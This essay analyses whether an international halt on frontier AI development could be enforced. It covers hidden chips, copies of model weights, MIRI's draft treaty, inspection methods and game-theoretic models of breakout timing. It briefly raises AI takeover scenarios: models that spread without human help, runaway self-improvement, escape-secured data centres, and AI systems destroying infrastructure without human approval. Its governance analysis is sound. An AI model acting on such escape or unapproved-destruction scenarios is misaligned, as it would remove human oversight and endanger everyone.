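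The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

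METR measured how fast capabilities improve, which is not the same as the rate of algorithmic progress. But if algorithmic progress also ran twice as fast, the number of chips needed would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and would drop from 100,000 to 1.7 in five years instead of ten. Anthropic has vast numbers of chips for experiments, and a rival in hiding would not, but it could still keep copies of today's models and use them as research assistants. An act in 2022 would have left rivals with only their human researchers, whereas an act now also leaves them with software that can do part of the work, which makes restrictions on human researchers less useful.

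### Models that already exist

A rival who has a finished model does not need to train one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies behind, because developers spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to others, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem.

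The timing of a decisive act therefore matters as much as its thoroughness. In the earlier example, B needed 24 months to replace its chips and 12 more to build its system. If B had already built the system and hidden a copy, it would only need enough chips to run it. It might find those within weeks, even if the act had burned 99.9 percent of the world's chips.

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on difficult benchmarks has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition between suppliers all contribute. A halt would weaken the contributions of hardware and competition, but even today's prices would not deter a government or a large company.

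### How quickly others catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall index. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI institute. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, so the shorter figures may understate the gap.

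All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let outsiders test. The leading companies have stronger models in-house, so other developers are further behind than the comparisons show. The gap is still a matter of months, so if an act stopped only the leaders, others would soon reach the level where the leaders had stopped.

It is harder to say whether those others could go further, but a dispute from the autumn of 2026 is relevant. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from models such as Claude and GPT. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and makes development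 much faster and also cheaper.

Even the agencies, which are a party to the dispute, accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research. They object to the scale at which the companies used it and to how the companies got access, which they say broke the American developers' terms of use.

If distillation matters as much as the agencies say, stopping the leaders would also slow the followers, who could copy what the leading models can do today but would then have no better model to learn from. If distillation only supplements the companies' own research, the followers have enough skill to continue past that point, and an act that spared them would put them in the lead. The published evidence doesn't show which is true. The Chinese companies publish new methods, which DeepSeek used in some of the models in Barnett's 2025 sample, so their progress seems unlikely to stop completely.

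### Cheaper hardware and new actors

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains rough estimates of how soon other developers would catch up if the leaders paused. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time to reach the present frontier. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

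As costs fall, more people could try to build the prevented system. The draft treaty puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3 billion, which only governments and very large companies could afford. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year (a = 3), the same system needs about 410 chips after five years, at a cost of $13 million. Thousands of organisations could afford that. Most would have no interest in building a dangerous AI, but an actor that wants to prevent anyone from building one has to worry about the few that do.

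Cheaper hardware adds to this effect, though much less than better algorithms do. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to data Barnett cites in the 2025 study. Over five years, that would reduce the $13 million to about $3.5 million. This trend is also the easiest to stop. If an act stops chip production, nobody makes better chips, and the price of existing ones will probably rise.

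New actors also make an agreement harder to reach or repair. Barnett's 2026 paper notes that the United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement today. That becomes less realistic if AI development spreads to more countries or if more countries stop following either power.

### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window* lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. "Training limits" here means a ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute, the kind of halt Barnett has in mind.

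| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips that nobody can track; new production that nobody can track | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or more capability from running models for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | |
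| Dangerous models | Building them; releasing them; releasing ones that can survive and spread without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and Barnett works for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. Some are open to question. For example, "almost impossible" may be too strong for algorithms, because people can lose practical skills even when the papers survive. But the general pattern is convincing, because everything in the first column is knowledge or software, which people can copy very easily.

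Better algorithms make small training sites more dangerous, and they can lead directly to a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, restraining training is no longer enough. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the actor must control those chips too. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could automate AI research, or that somebody could modify to do so. Restraining training might therefore stop being enough before any system can cause a catastrophe by itself.

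Barnett sees no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends that governments act early, since a warning signal might come too late. One would expect this conclusion from MIRI, but the compute formula also supports it for any act that slows algorithmic progress without stopping it. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year before the act and 1.3-fold a year afterwards, each year of waiting takes 4.2 years off the delay that the act would have caused.

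## What continuing enforcement would have to control

After a decisive act, rivals may still have hidden chips, working factories, published methods or copies of finished models. To keep them from resuming AI development, an actor has to control all of these. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, details how governments could do this by consent. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which acts only if its members agree. A technical body under the council would coordinate the monitoring. A country that imposed a halt by force would face much the same tasks, with less cooperation from the people it inspected.

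The table matches the treaty's main measures with the routes of return they should close.

| Measure | Route of return | What someone has to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Rivals use the chips they still have | Every large training run |
| Registration of chip clusters | Rivals keep chips in secret | Data centres, and buildings that might be data centres |
| Tracking of new chips | Rivals replace the chips they lost | Chip factories, their suppliers and their customers |
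| Limits on research | Better algorithms and chips reduce what rivals need | Researchers, laboratories and publications |
| Inspections and protection for whistleblowers | Governments run secret projects | Military and other closed sites |
| Export controls, sanctions and force | New actors start projects outside the treaty | Countries that never joined or have left |

### The treaty's measures

The treaty bans any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations, which is a third of the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to train V3. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer has to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

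A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. No treaty can recall those models, but this limit would keep people from improving them much.

MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so its draft treaty limits computation instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the same choice for a similar scheme and warns that better methods would soon make any fixed limit out of date. It suggests that experts revise the limit regularly, using tests of how well models perform for a given amount of compute. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency,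 but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The treaty requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster can train small models but is impractically slow for training a banned one. Owners keep their chips and may still run existing models on them.

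Governments get 120 days to find and register all these clusters. This looks optimistic even by MIRI's own estimates in an appendix, where inspectors register the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest only in the second year. Large data centres are conspicuous, but MIRI accepts that smaller clusters are harder to find, and calls its threshold challenging.

Inspectors monitor new chips from the factories that make the processors and memory through to installation in a declared facility. Any factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. The council may also cap total production, so that no member can accumulate a large stock, leave the treaty and race ahead. Members can usually buy chips from one another, but they need the council's consent to buy the machines that make them, because a factory can supply a country for many years and a chip stays useful for only a few.

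Inspectors then have to check what the registered chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart surveyed such methods and found that most of the technical ones still need years of development, but that physical access to a data centre can often substitute for them. As a crude fallback, the treaty requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this part of enforcement feasible largely because inspectors know where the chips are and can have the power cut.

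Undeclared sites are a harder case. The coalition can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each inspection needs the council's consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China, so under the current draft either could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

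If a country breaks the treaty's rules, the others start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They may do the same to a country that never joined. A country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but this does not in effect free it from the halt, because it has to surrender or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment during that time and remains a possible target afterwards.

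### Why limits on chips are not enough

MIRI calls its limits on research controversial and says that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It includes them because better algorithms would otherwise keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to find. Consider again a system that needs 100,000 chips today. If that number falls threefold a year, the system will need only 16 chips after eight years, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to register a cluster that small. If the limits on research slow the fall to 1.3-fold a year, getting down to 16 chips will take 33 years. Most of the length of a long halt would therefore come from the limits on research.

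Steady progress would give inspectors some warning, but MIRI also worries about sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

The treaty therefore bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and research on training them across many scattered sites. It also bans designing more efficient AI chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, remains legal if it does not advance general AI.

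Counting chips would not be enough to enforce these bans. In Barnett's 2025 study of past discoveries, about half needed no more than eight H100s, which is half the size of the largest cluster that can stay unregistered. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale requires a cluster that inspectors are more likely to know about. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would not stop a secret laboratory from making a discovery, but it would keep the laboratory from using it on the world's largest computers.

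The rest of the work is keeping track of people. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly interview the 5,000 technical staff every year, but not the millions with basic knowledge.

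Most people obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve with a tenth of the effort, especially if AI systems did some of the work.

### How long the halt lasts and what it costs

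MIRI expects the halt may have to last decades. It thinks a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but might not be long enough to solve alignment. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also expect that the necessary research could take decades. They list drawbacks of a halt, including that it is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy".

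The treaty has no end date, and its members would review it every three years. MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of success over many years and a consensus on which methods work, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Another possible condition is a single, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI. If other developers had to stay out while that project worked, somebody would still have to enforce this after the halt ended.

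MIRI concedes considerable drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. Governments might also abuse their control over chips and researchers, though MIRI considers this risk smaller than the concentration of power that a race to superintelligence could cause.

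MIRI's most important concession about competitive pressure is that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They would then face the same pressure as before the halt. This could happen even if no secret project existed, as long as inspectors couldn't rule one out.

### What changes once a dangerous model exists

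The treaty is tolerable largely because it allows people to keep using today's models. Inspectors therefore have to tell training from inference. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slowing the connections between chips can prevent training and still allow inference. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what anyone was using a model for.

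This arrangement works only while the existing models are safe to run. If one of them is dangerous, governments need to prevent anyone from running it, and because running a model takes only a few chips, it could happen in many more places than training could. If the world had ten million AI chips, they could form at most 1,000 clusters of 10,000, each perhaps enough to train a frontier model, or 1.25 million clusters of eight, each perhaps enough to run one. Most chips are in large data centres, so the actual number of separate sites would be far lower, but inspectors could no longer ignore the small ones.

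Inspectors would also need to know much more about each site. Barnett describes two approaches. Inspectors could look for forbidden tasks, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could ensure that chips run only approved models. Scher points out that the first approach would require them to monitor virtually every cluster able to run the model, because inference needs so few chips. The second requires them to decide which models are safe to approve, and nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Both approaches would be more intrusive than checking for training, because inspectors might want to see records of private conversations and business data.

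Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, since nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof records of the training run would prove it. Governments would have to watch the developer after the deletion, and someone might have moved a copy elsewhere before they started. A hidden stock of chips eventually breaks down or becomes obsolete, but a file can last as long as somebody keeps copying it, so governments would have to watch for copies indefinitely.

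The same burden arises with a model that can do much of the research needed to build a more dangerous one. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models were not obviously capable of this, and designed the treaty accordingly. That judgement now looks out of date. In 2026, METR tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. A treaty signed today would probably need to require monitoring of inference from the start, at least for the strongest models. Anthropic and its competitors still keep some of those models in-house, which makes them harder for governments to monitor.

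### Watching people or controlling the supply chain

Enforcement can concentrate on people who might build dangerous AI or on the equipment they would need. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on research illustrates the first approach. Eight are for finding secret projects, including interviews, searches, lie detectors, undercover operations and rewards for informants. Twelve are for organisations that admit to doing related work, and include stationing auditors in their offices, installing monitoring software on employees' computers and reviewing papers before publication. Only five concern the use of declared chips. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression.

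The second approach relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the lithography machines for the finest circuits. MIRI notes that China is developing its own supply chain, but still considers monitoring production quite feasible.

Al Ramiah and colleagues base most of their scheme on this supply chain. They propose a worldwide register of chips, records of every transfer, caps on production and chips that stop working without a valid licence. Sellers would also have to check who their customers are. Inspectors would learn a lot about companies that buy thousands of chips but very little about anyone else.

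Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling registered chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the first two remain feasible as falling compute requirements reduce the number of chips needed for a violation, although they cost more because more actors could commit one. Inspectors track every chip individually, so their work changes little whether a violation takes ten thousand chips or ten. The search for hidden chips fails first, because a small facility looks much like any other building and there are many more buildings to consider. Researchers can trace most existing AI chips to an owner from public information, but a large number remain unaccounted for.

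If tracking new chips works, governments only have to search for hidden ones once, when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock can't grow after that. The stock should also lose value, since companies normally replace AI chips after a few years, though an owner who couldn't buy new ones would probably use them for longer. Every year of uncontrolled sales adds to the stock that inspectors must later find by other means, which is a strong argument for controlling the supply chain early. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and only for specialised AI chips, so their conclusions don't cover a world in which ordinary computers are enough.

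MIRI's treaty combines control of chip factories with surveillance of researchers because neither is enough alone. Controlling the factories does nothing about chips already hidden or a researcher with a new idea. Surveillance of researchers becomes less useful as AI systems learn to do their work. Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but that with sufficiently capable AI it would need only compute. A secret project would then not need to recruit well-known scientists, whose disappearance from public life somebody might notice. Scher therefore ranks secret data centres as the most difficult problem. Monitoring AI systems does, however, raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

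### Christiano's "singleton-lite"

Paul Christiano defended a very strong form of supply-chain control in 2016. He had argued in *Handling destructive technology* (2016) that solving the problem of controlling AI only delays the need for global coordination, but is worthwhile anyway. In the discussion under *Recent AI control posts*, his summary of that month's writing, a reader objected that such coordination seemed impossible unless AI did "incredibly intrusive work all over the place". Christiano disagreed and described what he called a singleton-lite. A singleton is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Christiano's version has roughly a modern state's monopoly on force and exclusive access to all technology from after 1950.

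In a scenario Christiano described but did not recommend, the agency has all the powerful computers, so nobody else can run an AI. It also controls the chip factories, and the advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis needed to build them, so nobody else can make more computers. The agency mostly has to guard these sites and stop anyone from creating a parallel industry. That would take hundreds of people working together, and governments already watch criminal groups of that size. Christiano thought people would be much better off this way than in a world where everyone has a powerful computer and the authorities watch closely enough to prevent its misuse. Other readers objected strongly on grounds of liberty.

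The claim about factories has held up well. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Even when smaller factories are enough, they should be easier to find than the small data centres that would by then be dangerous. One reader pointed to North Korea's nuclear weapons as evidence that such controls fail. Christiano replied that nuclear controls had stopped most countries but not all. That may not be good enough for AI, since a single exception could cause the catastrophe.

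A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes people outside the agency start with almost nothing. That is true with a cut-off in 1950. However good algorithms become, they are of little use without a computer, so the agency is safe until a small workshop can make enough chips by itself. But MIRI's treaty lets people keep their ordinary computers and any cluster of up to 16 H100s. If that hardware is sufficient, they don't need to rebuild an industry.

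The argument then holds only while dangerous AI needs more hardware than people already own. The 100,000-chip system would need only a single H100 after about ten years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and after 44 years if it falls 1.3-fold a year. According to Barnett, controlling compute would probably become infeasible once dangerous AI needed only, for example, a single consumer graphics card. One person could then do what previously took an industry, and an agency that watches only large groups would miss it. The agency would have to confiscate ordinary computers or monitor what people do with them. MIRI doubts that such monitoring would be possible and considers it morally undesirable even if it were.

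A finished dangerous model would bring that point forward, since anyone with a copy needs only enough chips to run it. So it matters a great deal when the agency takes control. Christiano said that the 1950 cut-off was only an analogy and that a real singleton-lite might, for example, control all technology from after 2040. But everyone else would still have the computers of 2040, which might be enough with better algorithms.

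## How long two rival powers could keep a halt in force

Inspectors can tell each government whether the other is keeping to a halt, but the halt lasts only while both prefer it to racing. How much enforcement they need depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

### When waiting is the better choice

In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent, and otherwise your country leads the resulting world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10 percent, and the world order is somewhere between those two outcomes.

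Carlsmith does not put values on these world orders. Suppose one led by your country is worth 100 to you, one led by the rival 50, a shared one 75, and extinction nothing. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. Your expected results are then:

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

Each power does better to rush if its rival rushes, but to wait if its rival waits, because winning isn't worth an extra 40 percent chance of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. The race between A and B over a safety step was instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which each did better by cutting corners whatever the other did.

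In a stag hunt, a country will wait if it is confident enough that its rival is waiting too, even without the threat of punishment. With the values above, waiting is the better choice if you think the rival is at least 46 percent likely to wait. If a world led by the rival is worth only 20 to you, and a shared one 60, that threshold rises to 84 percent. If a rival-led world is worth less than about 11, you would rush even if you were certain that the rival was waiting, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. So two governments that could accept each other's victory need only enough inspection to reassure them, but if they consider the other's victory almost as bad as extinction, enforcement has to make cheating unprofitable.

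Carlsmith argues only that people shouldn't assume the actual race is a prisoner's dilemma, not that it is a stag hunt. If each country's project adds its own risk, holding back could even be best whatever the rival does. But a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would rush regardless and would not want a mutual halt. Between these extremes, expectations matter a good deal, because a government that announces that its rival will certainly race gives the rival a reason to race.

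### How a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped

Inspection can reassure a government only if it would reveal a secret project in time for the government to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time the government would have and how that changes during a halt. In the model, the leading country is six months ahead of the follower. Both stop when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the danger is that one secretly resumes. During the halt, both continue their safety research and keep adding chips.

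The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which here means picking up the leader's methods:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Each month, diffusion closes a share δ, about 10.6 percent, of the capability gap between the leader and the follower. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, so it needs 12 months to catch up even though it is only six months behind. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose the rates to fit them, so the 81 percent follows from those judgements and is not a measurement.

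Total compute in the model doubles every six months, whether or not a halt is in force. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. While both countries comply, the gap in capability doesn't change, but a secret project that starts later has more chips to work with. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that cheats after a year needs 8.61 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.74 months.

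Inspectors must uncover a secret project within the leader's response window, less any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Inspections that take ten months to do this are fast enough when the halt begins but too slow a year later, even though nobody has broken the agreement and the leader appears to be just as far ahead.

### Enough monitoring to deter, cheap enough to accept

Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for the monitoring they need. Each values a mutual halt at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. A country that secretly resumes and gets away with it receives 3.2, while one that keeps to the halt as its rival advances receives 0.6. Since 3.2 is more than 2.5 and 1.0 is more than 0.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

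Gan's result differs from Carlsmith's example largely because Gan sets the risk of racing alone at 20 percent. With Carlsmith's 50 percent, Gan's formula would give the cheater only 1.7, and neither government would be tempted to cheat. The temptation disappears once the risk exceeds 34 percent. The model therefore describes governments that consider the danger serious enough to want a halt but would still cheat on one without monitoring.

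Suppose monitoring would expose a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of a finding within a response window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

If the finding comes in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race, worth 1.0. Cheating is then no better than complying if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring at a rate of m findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and a halt is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. The required rate reaches this maximum when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9.

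| Month of the halt | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the halt after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 in Gan's game, monitoring could still deter both countries from racing, but they would rather race than pay for it. Racing has a value of 1.0. Even before then, they may not comply with the halt, because racing is an equilibrium throughout the game. Each country does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

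Monitoring "deters" cheating here only in the sense that a government would do no better on average by cheating than by complying. At the start of the halt, the required monitoring would expose a secret project in time in only 32 percent of cases, so a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. To reduce its chance of success to 10 percent, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the most they would pay for. If a single successful breakout could be catastrophic for everyone else, Gan's standard is too lenient, and countries would not voluntarily join a halt that met a stricter one at these prices.

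### What moves the date

Gan describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values the governments place on survival and on control over the future are assumptions with no evidence behind them, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. The table gives the last month in which both countries would keep the halt if one input changed.

| Change | Last month |
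|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never begins |
| The countries are equal, and a breakout needs a 12-month lead to be decisive | 12.4 |
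| The leader would get 60 percent of the control in an open race, not half | 2.9 |

The calculation ends at month 31.8, but the halt does not fail then. The example assumes a 36-month halt, and from month 31.8 on, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. Shared safety research helps sustain the halt, though it does not lengthen the response window. Gan assumes it reduces the risk of catastrophe under the halt from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the halt more valuable and cheating less attractive, so both countries would accept a shorter window.

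Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. MIRI guessed that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months. That is shorter than the critical window, so the halt could not begin with Gan's other inputs.

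Gan assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen position, which may overstate the danger the follower poses. In the model, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the entire 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This follower therefore has little to gain by cheating unless it can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's programme.

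The threat to restart also has to be believable, and it becomes less so as racing gets more dangerous, even though the danger makes a halt more valuable. Gan's game uses a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in an open race. The simulation behind it gives 80 percent, and at that level the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The countries would then keep the halt from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

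How much a halt achieves depends on what follows it. In the simulation, a mutual halt of 24 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish its programme thereby ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. If the other country also finishes its programme, the halt cuts the probability only from 99 to 79 percent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on something close to a decisive act at the end of the halt.

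### A limit on the growth of compute

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks during the halt only because compute keeps growing. If neither country could add chips, a secret project begun in the tenth year would take as long as one begun on the first day, so the window would stay the same length. Gan does not work out this case, but it follows from the mathematics. With slower growth, the window would shrink more slowly. In the main example, the agreement fails once compute has grown about ninefold, which takes 19 months if compute quadruples every year and much longer if it only doubles.

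Cheaper monitoring and shared safety research only let the countries tolerate a shorter window. A cap on compute keeps the window from shrinking, which makes it the most valuable addition to a long halt. It probably also requires the largest sacrifice, because countries would give up everything else they could have done with the chips.

A cap is enough in the model only because Gan assumes that complying countries also stop all research into more capable AI. If algorithms kept improving, the response window would shrink even with a fixed stock of chips. This is a good argument for combining the cap with limits on research, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

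### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for a verified slowdown that Axios reported in July 2026, would let compute grow. The group's scenario, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did nothing. Instead, they reach an agreement in 2029 and raise the permitted level of capability together. They pause in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040.

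Plan A has an end date because its planners don't expect any such deal to last. Scott Alexander, a contributor to the plan, explains their reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Agreements between rivals tend to collapse within a few decades. The planners also estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using those chips could set off runaway AI improvement after somewhat more than a decade. Eventually, such a project would need so little compute that neither government could verify the other's compliance.

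The planners therefore try to shorten the time needed. Up to billions of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment in data centres secured against escape. Once people were very sure they had aligned AI, around 2040 in the scenario, they would give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar matters, so that a breakdown of the deal would be less dangerous.

In Gan's main example, the halt fails in less than 20 months, but that example assumes that compute quadruples every year. Plan A's own figures, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, have the world's stock of AI compute growing by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. At those rates, the ninefold increase in Gan's example would take roughly three to nine years, or four to five in the middle of the range. On this rough calculation, a five-year pause is about as long as a halt could last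 with Gan's other inputs unchanged. But Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries by making research public and giving China a larger share of the world's compute, and in Gan's model a narrower gap shortens the time a halt can last.

Forethought, a research organisation, is more worried about the compute that would already have accumulated. It reads the figures as showing that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one. A government that suspected a rival of preparing to break the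 deal would have little time to check and a strong reason to go first. If Forethought is right, a failed pause would lead to a worse race than the one it interrupted.

The AI Futures Project proposes keeping a halt in force through what Forethought calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement in reverse. If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres, eliminating most of the compute built since the agreement.

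This would reset Gan's clock, but only if the injured side acted within days and was willing to act at all. Forethought doubts its willingness more than its speed. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. If they destroyed each other's data centres, they would be left with the chips they had stored at the start, and the United States would have ten times as many of those as China. Punishing an American violation would therefore reduce China from about half of American compute to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots. These might make up most of the economy by then, and a president who hadn't negotiated the deal might well hesitate to retaliate.

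Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

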